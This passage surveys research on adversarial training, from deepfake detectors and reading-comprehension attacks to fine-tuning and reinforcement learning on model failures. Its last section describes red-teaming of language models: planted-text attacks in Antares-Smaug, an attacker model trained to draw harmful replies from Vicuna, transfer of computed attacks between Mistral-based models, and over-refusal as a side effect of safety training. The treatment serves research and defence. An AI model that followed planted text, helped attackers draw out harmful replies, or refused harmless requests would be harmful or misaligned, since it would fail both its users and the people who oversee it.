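*Deepfake detectors are DUMB* tests robustness more directly. The researchers trained five detectors of forged faces on a mixture of 80% ordinary and 20% attacked pictures. In one version, all the attacks came from a model with the detector's own architecture. In another, the same number of attacks came from models with several architectures. Both versions used the same three attack methods. The table shows the percentage of attacks that succeeded, depending on how the attacker's source model compared with the detector.

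| Training attacks | Same architecture | Different architecture | Different architecture, new picture collection |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85.7 | 68.7 | 55.8 |
| From the detector's own architecture | 1.1 | 20.1 | 60.8 |
| From several architectures | 5.2 | 6.2 | 57.0 |

Training on adversarial examples from several sources cut the success rate of attacks generated with a different architecture from 20.1% to 6.2%, and did only 4 points worse when the architectures matched. The mixture is therefore the better choice for a developer who doesn't know which model an attacker will use. But on a new set of images, neither kind of adversarial training did better than none.

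Two features of the test make the results look better than they are. The researchers computed the test attacks on the original detectors, not the retrained ones. The 1.1% therefore shows that a detector can learn to resist attacks on its predecessor, but a new attack on the retrained detector might succeed far more often. The training mixture also included attacks from the architectures used to generate the test attacks, so the 6.2% may partly reflect training on those same architectures. Tramèr and colleagues instead tested with attacks from models they had kept out of training.

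The self-advantage also can't be calculated from the table. No detector was trained only on attacks from a single other architecture, so there is nothing to compare with training on a detector's own attacks.

### Overfitting to one attack

The same study shows that the protection can be narrow. After detectors trained on one-step attacks from their own architecture, that kind of attack succeeded at most 1.4% of the time, but multi-step attacks from the same source succeeded 8% to 72% of the time, depending on the detector. When training included two of the three attack methods, the one left out succeeded in 30% to 36% of cases.

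Text is harder to attack automatically than images, because a program can't change a word slightly, as it can a pixel, and changing one word can reverse a sentence's meaning. *Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems* (Jia and Liang, 2017) avoids this problem in its Adversarial SQuAD dataset by adding a misleading sentence to the end of each passage and leaving the question and original text unchanged.

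Their program first alters a copy of the question to be about something else. "What ABC division handles domestic television distribution?" becomes a question about NBC and foreign distribution. The program then picks a fake answer of a suitable type and combines it with the altered question to form a statement, "The NBC division of Central Park handles foreign television distribution." People correct the grammar, and the program tries the corrected versions on the target model and keeps the most damaging one.

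Jia and Liang tested whether training would help by adding an uncorrected sentence of this kind to each training passage and training BiDAF on both the altered and original passages. They also built a variant of the attack that puts the sentence at the start of the passage and uses a different list of fake answers.

| Test | F1, original training | F1, with misleading sentences |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary SQuAD | 75.8 | 75.1 |
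| Original attack | 34.8 | 70.4 |
| Variant | 34.3 | 39.2 |

BiDAF gained 35.6 points on the attack it had trained on and 4.9 on the variant. It had apparently learned to ignore the last sentence and to reject the usual fake answers. The training sentences were generated without using any target model, so BiDAF overfitted to the generation method rather than to any model's weaknesses.

This attack also shows that adversarial examples can transfer well between models without being useful training data. Sentences chosen to fool BiDAF lowered BiDAF's F1 from 75.5 to 34.3, and sentences chosen to fool Match-LSTM, a different design, lowered it to 40.3. Another of Jia and Liang's attacks searches for the string of words, usually gibberish, that most damages one particular model. It lowered BiDAF's F1 to 4.8 when aimed at BiDAF, but only to 57.1 when aimed at Match-LSTM. The sentence attack transferred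 far better, yet training on it barely helped against a slightly different version.

### Imitating human attackers

A program can learn to generate adversarial examples from ones that people have written, instead of following a fixed recipe. In *Break it, Imitate it, Fix it*, Sinha, Balashankar and colleagues (2023) trained a text generator, T5, on the first round of *Adversarial NLI*, which people had written to target BERT. They added the new examples T5 generated to BERT's training data, then tested BERT on the later human-written rounds, which targeted RoBERTa.

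They used two methods. In direct imitation, T5 writes a hypothesis for a given context and label. In guided imitation, a small classifier also steers T5 towards the intended label word by word. Guided imitation mostly recombines phrases. From one human example about the population of Nassau County and another about a mountain resort, it produced "Crystal Mountain population increased from 2010 to 2016."

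For comparison, the researchers tried both programs that replace words in existing examples and guided imitation of standard data. The table gives BERT's accuracy in percent, averaged over three runs. The baseline model had trained on SNLI, MNLI and the first human round.

| Examples added to the baseline | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 44.1 | 32.5 | 29.4 |
| Word replacement (TextFooler) | 24.1 | 27.9 | 30.3 |
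| Word replacement (BERT-Attack) | 35.1 | 29.0 | 31.3 |
| Guided imitation of standard data | 33.9 | 33.7 | 33.5 |
| Direct imitation of round 1 | 48.2 | 39.1 | 40.2 |
| Guided imitation of round 1 | 50.1 | 43.4 | 39.9 |

Training on examples that imitated human attackers improved scores on all three rounds. Training on examples made by word replacement lowered scores on the first two rounds and made little difference on the third, where every score stayed below the 33% expected from guessing.

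The gain on round 3 is surprisingly large. When Nie and colleagues added about 45,000 real examples from round 2, BERT reached only 33.4% on that test, compared with 40% with imitations of round 1. The two studies trained their models differently, and a result this strong needs replication. Training on the imitations also lowered accuracy on SNLI and MNLI.

How often examples fooled a model was again a poor guide to their value. Correctly labelled TextFooler examples fooled the baseline 98% of the time, compared with 87% for direct imitation and 88% for guided imitation. Correct labels don't explain the difference in value either. Sinha and colleagues checked 100 examples from each method and found the right label on 51% of TextFooler's, 39% of the direct imitations and 78% of the guided ones. It is unclear why the direct imitations worked so well with so many wrong labels.

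About 1,000 human examples were enough to train a useful generator, although BERT still trained on all 16,900 from round 1. In a second task, detecting hate speech, guided imitation improved BERT's results on later rounds by only about as much as the uncertainty in the scores.

All these tests used examples that people had written before the new models existed. In *Improving Question Answering Model Robustness with Synthetic Adversarial Data Generation*, Bartolo and colleagues let people attack the finished models. Their generator learned from 10,000 SQuAD questions and the three question sets from *Beat the AI*. It then wrote questions about SQuAD passages, and six RoBERTa models answered them. If at least five models gave the intended answer, the question kept that answer. Otherwise, if at least two models agreed on an answer, it became the new label. The researchers discarded the remaining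 questions.

The process produced 314,811 questions. They imitate the questions people write to fool a model, but RoBERTa could already answer many of them. The researchers trained RoBERTa first on these questions and then on the human-written ones. They randomly assigned workers to one of four models and paid a bonus for each valid question the model got wrong.

| RoBERTa's training data | F1 on the RoBERTa test | Questions that fooled the model |
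|---|---|---|
| SQuAD | 26.4 | 20.7% |
| SQuAD and *Beat the AI* | 53.1 | 17.6% |
| The same, plus synthetic questions | 58.0 | 8.8% |
| The same, plus 1.5 million more on other passages | 57.8 | 12.3% |

The synthetic questions halved the rate at which people fooled the model, from 17.6% for the best model without them to 8.8%. On the fixed test, by contrast, the human-written adversarial questions doubled RoBERTa's score and the synthetic ones added only 4.9 points. A large gain on old adversarial questions evidently doesn't guarantee much protection against people who can adapt. Only 30 to 40 workers tried to fool each model, so the exact rates are uncertain, as is the apparent harm from adding more synthetic questions.

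Bartolo and colleagues also trained ELECTRA on the same synthetic questions, with the labels that RoBERTa had helped to choose. ELECTRA gained 0.4 F1 points on the BiDAF test, 2.2 on the BERT test and 3.0 on the RoBERTa test, compared with RoBERTa's gains of 2.1, 3.5 and 4.9. On average, ELECTRA got about half of RoBERTa's benefit, much as ALBERT did with human-written examples aimed at RoBERTa. The reason for the smaller benefit is as uncertain as it was for ALBERT, because ELECTRA started with higher scores and had less room to improve, and the researchers trained it only once.

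## Large language models trained on their own or another model's failures

RoBERTa and ELECTRA learned from short answers copied from a passage. It hardly mattered who picked an answer, because "gravity" is the same answer whichever model chose it. Current language models learn from whole written answers, and a language model often writes both the hard questions and the answers.

A model's "own data" can therefore mean questions that the model fails, as in the earlier experiments, or answers that it wrote in its usual wording. If model A learns more from its own data than from model B's, the questions may match A's weaknesses better, or the answers may be easier for A to imitate.

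Wording matters because of how ordinary fine-tuning works. The program adjusts the model to make each word of the training answer more probable, by lowering

loss = −Σ log p(word | question and preceding words)

Suppose two ten-word answers both say correctly that a photograph shows no baseball cap. The model gives each word of its own answer a probability of 0.8 and each word of another model's answer a probability of 0.4, so the total losses are 2.2 and 9.2 respectively. Both answers teach the same fact, but training on the other model's answer would also change the model's style, which can make it worse at things it already does well.

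### LLaVA and Qwen trained on each other's data

The nearest recent equivalent to the crossed experiment in *Beat the AI* uses vision-language models, which answer questions about pictures. In *When Prompts Override Vision*, Khayatan, Parekh and colleagues (2026) trained two open models, LLaVA-1.5-7B (2023) and Qwen2-VL-7B (2024), each on data made with its own answers and then on data made with the other's.

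LLaVA and Qwen both tend to accept false premises in questions about images. For example, one picture of a batter with a bat but no cap is paired with the question, "What logo appears on the baseball cap worn by the batter?" The model should answer that there is no cap. Before training, LLaVA rejected such premises 6% of the time and Qwen 58%. Failure to recognize objects explains little of this, since both models were usually right when asked directly whether an object was present, except when the object was absent but typical of the scene.

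To build the training data, GPT-5 mini wrote questions about objects that were or were not in computer-generated pictures. The model that supplied the data then answered them with a hint attached. A correct hint produced a good answer, and a misleading hint produced a bad one. If the hint had changed the answer enough, the pair went into the data set. Training used direct preference optimisation (DPO), which makes the good ("chosen") answer more probable relative to the bad ("rejected") one by lowering

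−log σ(β × [log(p(chosen)/p₀(chosen)) − log(p(rejected)/p₀(rejected))])

Here p is the probability of an answer under the model being trained, p₀ is its probability under the model before training, σ is the logistic function, and β is a constant.

The table gives the results, in percent correct, when each model trained on 20,000 examples of its own data.

| Model | Training | Present objects | Unrelated absent objects | Plausible absent objects | False premises |
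|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA | none | 94.9 | 89.2 | 58.5 | 5.9 |
| LLaVA | own data | 87.4 | 94.0 | 76.5 | 83.5 |
| Qwen | none | 93.3 | 96.6 | 85.3 | 58.0 |
| Qwen | own data | 93.4 | 96.1 | 83.3 | 80.4 |

Both models learned to reject false premises, but they also rejected true ones more often. On a separate test with questions about objects that are in the picture, LLaVA's accuracy fell from 100% to 76% and Qwen's from 88% to 75%.

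When the researchers trained each model on the other's data, LLaVA's data improved Qwen's handling of false premises less than Qwen's own data had, and left Qwen's object recognition largely unchanged. Qwen's data greatly improved LLaVA's handling of false premises but made LLaVA worse at recognising objects. Khayatan and colleagues conclude that a model's own data tends to work best for it, but that another model's data is still clearly better than no training.

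The results of the swap appear only as points on a graph, so the self-advantage can't be calculated exactly. The reported pattern could arise without any special match between model and data. If Qwen's data were better at teaching a model to reject false premises, Qwen would do worse with LLaVA's data and LLaVA would do well with Qwen's. The method gives a reason to expect such a difference in quality, because a model that ignores a hint produces a poor pair.

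LLaVA's loss in recognition looks more like a mismatch, but a difference in the data could also explain it. In another experiment, the researchers trained LLaVA on 9,000 pairs in which one answer mentioned an object that the other did not. It rejected 81% of false premises and recognised 75% of present objects. With 9,000 pairs that differed only in details, the figures were 64% and 88%. Data that pushes a model harder to deny that things are present improves its rejection of false premises but worsens its recognition, and Qwen's data may have pushed harder than LLaVA's.

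Training settings are another possible cause. Khayatan and colleagues also trained LLaVA on their reconstruction of Antidote, an earlier data set. LLaVA rejected 40% of false premises with the settings from the original work and 82% with settings they tuned themselves. Changing the settings can therefore matter more than any plausible difference between data aimed at a model's own failures and data aimed at another model's. A fair swap needs equal tuning for all four combinations of model and data.

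### Hard questions or familiar answers

This experiment provides little evidence about questions aimed at a model's weaknesses, because GPT-5 mini wrote the false-premise questions from captions without checking which ones LLaVA or Qwen would fail. The two data sets differed mainly in the source of their answers, so any real advantage a model gets from its own data here probably comes from the answers being familiar to it.

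DPO should reduce the effect of style somewhat, because a single model usually wrote both answers in a pair. An unfamiliar phrase that appears in both doesn't train the model towards either answer. Style becomes a problem when it differs within the pair. In one version of the data, Qwen's chosen picture descriptions averaged 95 tokens (words or pieces of words) and its rejected ones 185. A model trained only on those descriptions wrote captions that were over 70% shorter and made fewer false statements, partly because they said less.

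Part of the data also suggests that familiar wording isn't essential. For some questions about objects that were present, GPT-5 mini wrote the rejected answer, giving the object a wrong colour or another wrong detail. For others, the model being trained wrote it after a misleading hint. Khayatan and colleagues removed each kind of pair in turn while keeping the total number of examples fixed. Removing the pairs with GPT-5 mini's answers hurt performance more on every benchmark. But GPT-5 mini's mistakes were subtler, so the comparison changes the content of the answers as well as their style.

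Evidence from ordinary fine-tuning is mixed. *Pioneer Agent* (Atreja, White and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which Claude Sonnet 4.6 collects data for small models, trains them and chooses what to try next. On a programming task, Qwen3-8B scored 96.9% after training on its own correct solutions and 94.5% when the system added solutions by GPT-4.1. The system's explanation was that GPT-4.1's solutions clashed with Qwen's style. The difference is weak evidence, since it would be only about four of the 164 problems in HumanEval, the benchmark for this task.

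Answers from other models were far more useful to a weaker model. Llama 3.2-3B scored 48% on a set of school science questions after training on bare answers, and 69% after training on written reasoning by larger models. The score was almost the same with reasoning from GPT-4.1 (68.6%) as with reasoning from DeepSeek-R1 (68.9%). A model can learn from its own answers only where it already produces some good ones. Qwen could produce some on the programming task, but Llama, before this training, often failed even to pick one of the options on the science questions.

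A model's own data can mean the questions it fails or the answers it writes. To separate the two, researchers could collect the questions that model A fails and those that model B fails, then have each model write correct answers to both sets, with help where necessary. Training both models on each of the four resulting data sets would give eight results. Researchers could then calculate the self-advantage for questions with the source of the answers held fixed, and the self-advantage for answers with the questions held fixed. The LLaVA and Qwen experiment comes close to the second calculation but not the first.

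### Reinforcement learning on problems a model fails

Reinforcement learning avoids much of the difficulty with answer style. The model writes its own attempts at a problem, and a program checks each final answer against a reference. Only the problem and a short reference answer, such as a number, come from outside, so the model never has to imitate another model's prose.

A common method is group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). The model makes several attempts at each problem, and the program gives attempt i the score

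(rᵢ − average reward) / standard deviation of the rewards

where rᵢ is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. Training makes attempts with positive scores more likely and attempts with negative scores less likely. If two of eight attempts succeed, each success scores 1.73 and each failure −0.58. If all eight fail, there is no difference between them and the model learns nothing.

Problems that a model always fails are therefore useless as training data for this method, but they may show what sort of problem the model needs. *SwS* (Liang, Li and colleagues, 2025) used failures this way. The researchers trained Qwen2.5 models on mathematics problems and noted the ones on which accuracy never reached 50% and tended to fall during training. A Llama model listed the concepts in these problems and combined them into new problems, writing more for the topics Qwen had failed most. Another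 model supplied reference answers. The researchers then kept the new problems that Qwen solved on only some attempts, for example 25% to 75% of them.

The last step also removes many faulty problems. If the reference answer is wrong, Qwen will rarely give the same wrong answer, so its measured success rate is close to zero and the problem is dropped. Selecting only the problems a model fails would keep these faulty ones. Liang and colleagues relied on the filter when they had a generally weaker model write the reference answers for a 7B Qwen model. After filtering and further training, the Qwen model still improved in all seven areas of a mathematics test.

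In the main experiment, each model trained on its original problems plus 40,000 new ones. The comparison model trained for the same number of steps on the original problems alone. The table shows average scores over eight mathematics tests, including the 2024 and 2025 editions of AIME, an American competition with 30 problems a year. The published average uses a single attempt at each AIME problem, and the last column recalculates the gain using the average of 32 attempts.

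| Qwen2.5 model | Original problems | New problems added | Gain | Gain with 32 attempts on AIME |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3B | 40.4 | 42.9 | 2.5 | 2.7 |
| 7B | 46.7 | 56.7 | 10.0 | 8.3 |
| 32B | 60.7 | 68.4 | 7.7 | 4.3 |

The 32B model's gain shrinks most when scores are averaged over 32 attempts. On AIME 2025, its single-attempt score rose from 2 problems to 12, but its average rose only from 24.6% to 31.8%. The remaining gains are large, but the comparison model was not trained on any new problems, so it is unclear how much of the benefit came from targeting Qwen's weaknesses.

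A smaller experiment with the 7B model comes closer. Liang and colleagues chose 40,000 existing problems from a large collection, either at random or because they resembled problems the model had failed. The model did better after training on the problems that resembled its failures. It soon solved the random ones every time and could learn nothing more from them. But the targeted problems were also harder, and equally hard problems on other topics might have worked just as well. When the researchers compared new problems of different difficulty, easy ones gave the fastest early progress and hard ones the most lasting improvement.

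The gain was smallest when the data was closest to being purely self-made. Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct wrote the new problems, judged their quality and supplied the reference answers itself. Its average score rose by 1.2 points, from 56.6 to 57.8, and its AIME score fell. The researchers suspect that the 14B model couldn't write hard enough problems. It had also received more prior training than the other models, which may also help explain the smaller gain.

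All the trained models belonged to the Qwen2.5 family, and none trained on problems built from another family's failures. Under GRPO's formula, a problem helps only if the trained model's attempts at it include both successes and failures. With eight attempts, this happens 99% of the time if the model's success rate is 50%, but only 34% of the time if it is 95%. This suggests that problems chosen to suit a weak model would mostly be wasted on a strong one, whatever its family.

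Developers can correct for this by filtering the old problems again, keeping the ones the new model solves only sometimes. This matches the difficulty to the new model without anyone having to write new problems, but it wouldn't add problems about weaknesses that the earlier model didn't have.

### Searching for failures and repairing them

*PROBELLM* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes an automated system that looks for a model's weaknesses across many subjects. The system starts from existing test questions and has GPT-5.2 write new ones, using web searches and short programs to check the answers. It splits its search between unexplored topics and variations on questions that have already caused failures, then groups the failures by common cause.

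Huang and colleagues used GRPO to train two models on a mixture of questions the models had failed and questions they had answered correctly. Performance on other questions from the search improved as the training set grew to about 150 to 200 examples, then fell slightly. The researchers suggest that larger sets contained too many similar failures. Scores on ordinary benchmarks stayed stable, perhaps because the mixture included questions the models could already answer.

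A couple of hundred examples is far fewer than the 10,000 in each *Beat the AI* set. But the test questions came from the same search as the training questions, and the untrained model had got most of the test questions wrong. Part of the gain may therefore come from retraining alone, as with the fresh copies of BERT. Measuring how much would require a comparison with copies trained for as long on ordinary questions.

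Some apparent failures may also come from faulty questions. Human reviewers judged that about 6.4% of the generated questions had a wrong reference answer. DeepSeek-V3.2 failed 36% of the questions derived from MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, while Llama-3.1-8B failed 86%. If the 6.4% applies to both sets and each faulty question counts as a failure, about 18% of DeepSeek's apparent failures come from faulty questions, compared with 7% of Llama's. Human-written adversarial data had the same problem with stronger target models.

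The search also found that failures changed between model generations. Tested with the same method, GPT-3.5 failed 75% of the questions, and its failures formed 16 groups. GPT-5.2 failed 29%, and its failures formed five groups, one of which concerned a fine point of spectroscopy. A collection of GPT-3.5's failures would probably contain many questions that GPT-5.2 can answer and few from the narrow fields where GPT-5.2 still fails.

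*Pioneer Agent* tests whether a system can also identify which failures are worth training on. Atreja and colleagues took arithmetic word problems and corrupted some of them. Some changes, such as spelling mistakes, left the original answer correct. Others, such as changing "bought" to "didn't buy", made it wrong. The system had to keep problems with the first kind of change and discard those with the second. The table gives Qwen3-8B's accuracy, in percent, on 572 new problems in a version of the experiment where every training problem had a corrected answer.

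| Training data | Corrupted problems | Clean problems | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 49.4 | 66.3 | 56.6 |
| Everything, unfiltered (40% harmful) | 55.1 | 76.9 | 64.4 |
| Failures and random clean problems | 58.6 | 81.7 | 68.5 |
| Clean problems only | 62.6 | 82.5 | 71.2 |
| Failures filtered by the system | 61.7 | 86.2 | 72.2 |

The system's selection beat clean data by one point, or about six problems, but each score has a standard error of about 1.9 points from the choice of test problems alone. Ordinary problems alone thus gave nearly all the improvement over the untrained model, and using its failures carelessly gave worse results than not using them.

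In a more realistic version, nobody corrected about 30% of the failures on corrupted problems, and Qwen trained on its own wrong answers. Its accuracy fell from 71.6% to 62.6% after the first batch, even though the answers were in its own style. The system's accuracy rose from 75.9% to 81.2% over three batches, but it could not have fallen, because the system went back to the previous model whenever a new one did worse.

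Atreja and colleagues also describe failures that more training didn't fix. In one case, a small classifier that doesn't generate text had made 453 errors sorting customers' requests into 30 categories. After retraining, it got 450 of them right, but the training data included corrected versions of the same requests, so the result doesn't show how much retraining helped with new ones. Of the three remaining errors, one was a question about the weather that the data set had labelled as a question about replacing a bank card. The other two were unusual or ambiguous. The system added 17 examples to fix the three errors, but accuracy on the 453 requests fell from 99.3% to 98.5%, so it discarded the change.

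Llama 3.2-3B reached 48.6% on trivia questions, and the system attributed the remaining errors to the number of facts a model of that size can hold. This is a limit of the target model, as with BiDAF, and a larger model could probably learn more from the same questions.

In *Illuminating Blind Spots of Language Models with Targeted Agent-in-the-Loop Synthetic Data*, Lippmann, Spaan and Yang (2024) tried to repair whole blind spots instead of single errors. They collected mistakes that BERT and Llama 2 made with high confidence. People or GPT-3.5 then proposed an explanation for a mistake, suggested another weakness the model might have, and wrote new examples of both. The trained models only chose labels, so they had no written answers to imitate.

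Confident errors fell by 22% with GPT-3.5's examples and 16% with human-written ones, while accuracy stayed about the same. The models therefore probably still made many of the same mistakes, but with less confidence, which is useful when a person reviews uncertain answers. Li and Michael found the opposite effect with human-written adversarial data, which made models more overconfident.

### Fixed and adaptive attacks in safety training

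Developers who want a model to resist attacks can train it on a fixed collection of attacks or use an attacker that adapts to the model. Fixed collections require few resources and are easy to share, but the model may learn to resist only the attacks it has seen.

In *Antares-Smaug* (2026), researchers trained a model on four types of attack that alter or add to the text it reads, and trained a control on the same number of extra examples without attacks. They tested both models on attack types that were in the training data and on types that were not.

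| Attacks in the test | In the training data? | Success against control (%) | Success after training (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted text | yes | 20.0 | 0.4 |
| New kinds of planted sentence | no | 33.4 | 3.4 |
| Disguised or label-filled text | no | 15.1 | 6.6 |
| Misleading descriptions and decoys | no | 5.0 | 2.9 |
| Unusual characters and new kinds of flooding | no | 25.4 | 20.2 |

Training cut the success of new planted sentences by 90%, but that of the last group by only 20%. A model trained on just one type of planted text resisted the other types almost as well. The protection carried over to attacks that looked alike, even if their exact wording differed. In a fixed collection, having many dissimilar types of attack may therefore matter more than having many examples of each.

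In *Forewarned is Forearmed*, Li, Gao and colleagues (2024) trained one language model to write requests that made another respond harmfully. After each round, the attacker learned to prefer the requests that had succeeded. Against Vicuna-7B, an older open chat model, one attacker's success rate rose from 5% before this training to 88% after three rounds.

The researchers then told Vicuna to answer these requests safely and trained it on the resulting answers, so both the failures and the wording of the answers were its own. For comparison, they trained Vicuna on requests that the same attacker generated before it was trained to find failures. The table shows how often, in percent, Vicuna responded harmfully to three fixed sets of requests. The attackers' starting examples also came from HH-RLHF.

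| Attacker | Training requests | HH-RLHF | AdvBench | MaliciousInstruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | none | 5.36 | 3.46 | 24 |
| OpenLLaMA-3B | general | 1.41 | 1.15 | 4 |
| OpenLLaMA-3B | failure-seeking | 2.16 | 0.38 | 0 |
| Llama-2-7B | general | 2.07 | 0.77 | 6 |
| Llama-2-7B | failure-seeking | 1.60 | 0.38 | 0 |

If Vicuna wrote the safe answers in both conditions, this comparison isolates the effect of the questions. Requests aimed at Vicuna's failures gave better protection in five of the six comparisons. However, averaged over the three tests, general requests alone account for 87% of the total reduction with the first attacker and 78% with the second. The remaining reduction amounts to only a few requests, since MaliciousInstruct has only 100.

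Li and colleagues also tried the method on two tasks in which GPT-4o mini wrote the answers. For arithmetic, they trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct. The model scored 80.9% on the GSM8K test after training on failure-seeking questions and 81.4% after training on general questions. On a more adversarial version of the test, it scored 59.3% and 59.0%, respectively. Both differences are small enough to be due to chance.

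The other task was to teach Vicuna to be less confident when it was likely to be wrong. The score measures how well a model's confidence separates its right answers from its wrong ones, with a maximum of 1. Training on 2,448 general questions gave a score of 0.685. The same number of failure-seeking questions gave 0.703, about the same as the 0.701 from human-written questions. With 10,000 questions, the scores were 0.729 for general questions and 0.763 for failure-seeking ones. Quadrupling the number of general questions therefore helped more than switching to failure-seeking questions at the smaller size.

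Targeting helped most in the safety task, where the model wrote its own answers, but the three tasks differ in too many other ways to show that this was the reason.

Adaptive attackers can settle on a few successful tricks. Llama-2-7B-chat was harder to attack than Vicuna, and the Llama-2-7B attacker succeeded only 8.5% of the time after three rounds. Over those rounds, its score for how much requests differed from earlier ones fell from 35.4 to 2.4. Human writers working against a fixed RoBERTa model also produced less varied examples than those working against an updated one.

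In this method the target stays fixed while the attacker learns, and is trained only at the end. Newer self-play methods train both together. Huang and colleagues mention one from 2025 in which the defender meets new threats as the attacker finds them. As with computed attacks on images, a model may learn to defeat only its training partner. A convincing test would use a new attacker that can adapt to the finished model, whereas the three sets of requests in the table were fixed in advance.

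Those sets also can't reveal over-refusal, where a model rejects harmless requests because they resemble harmful ones. A model that refused everything would get a perfect score. Overcorrection can be large, as it was when LLaVA and Qwen began to answer that objects were absent when they were present. Safety training also needs a test with harmless requests.

None of these safety experiments trains one model family on attacks found against another and compares the result with training on attacks found against the family itself. Vicuna was trained on requests aimed at Vicuna, and the attacks in *Antares-Smaug* came from predefined types. Li and colleagues also collected requests aimed at Llama-2-7B-chat, so training each model on both collections would be a natural next step. But Vicuna is derived from Llama 2, so this would be another easy case of transfer.

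The closest available evidence is about the attacks themselves, not about training on them. In *AnchorRep* (2026), attacks computed on Hermes-2, a model built on Mistral-7B, succeeded 58% and 75% of the time against two other Mistral-based models. Attacks computed on those two succeeded only 11% and 13% of the time against Hermes-2. Even between closely related models, then, attacks built against one can expose many of the other's weaknesses while attacks built against the other expose few of the first's. A test that swaps safety data between models would therefore have to run in both directions.
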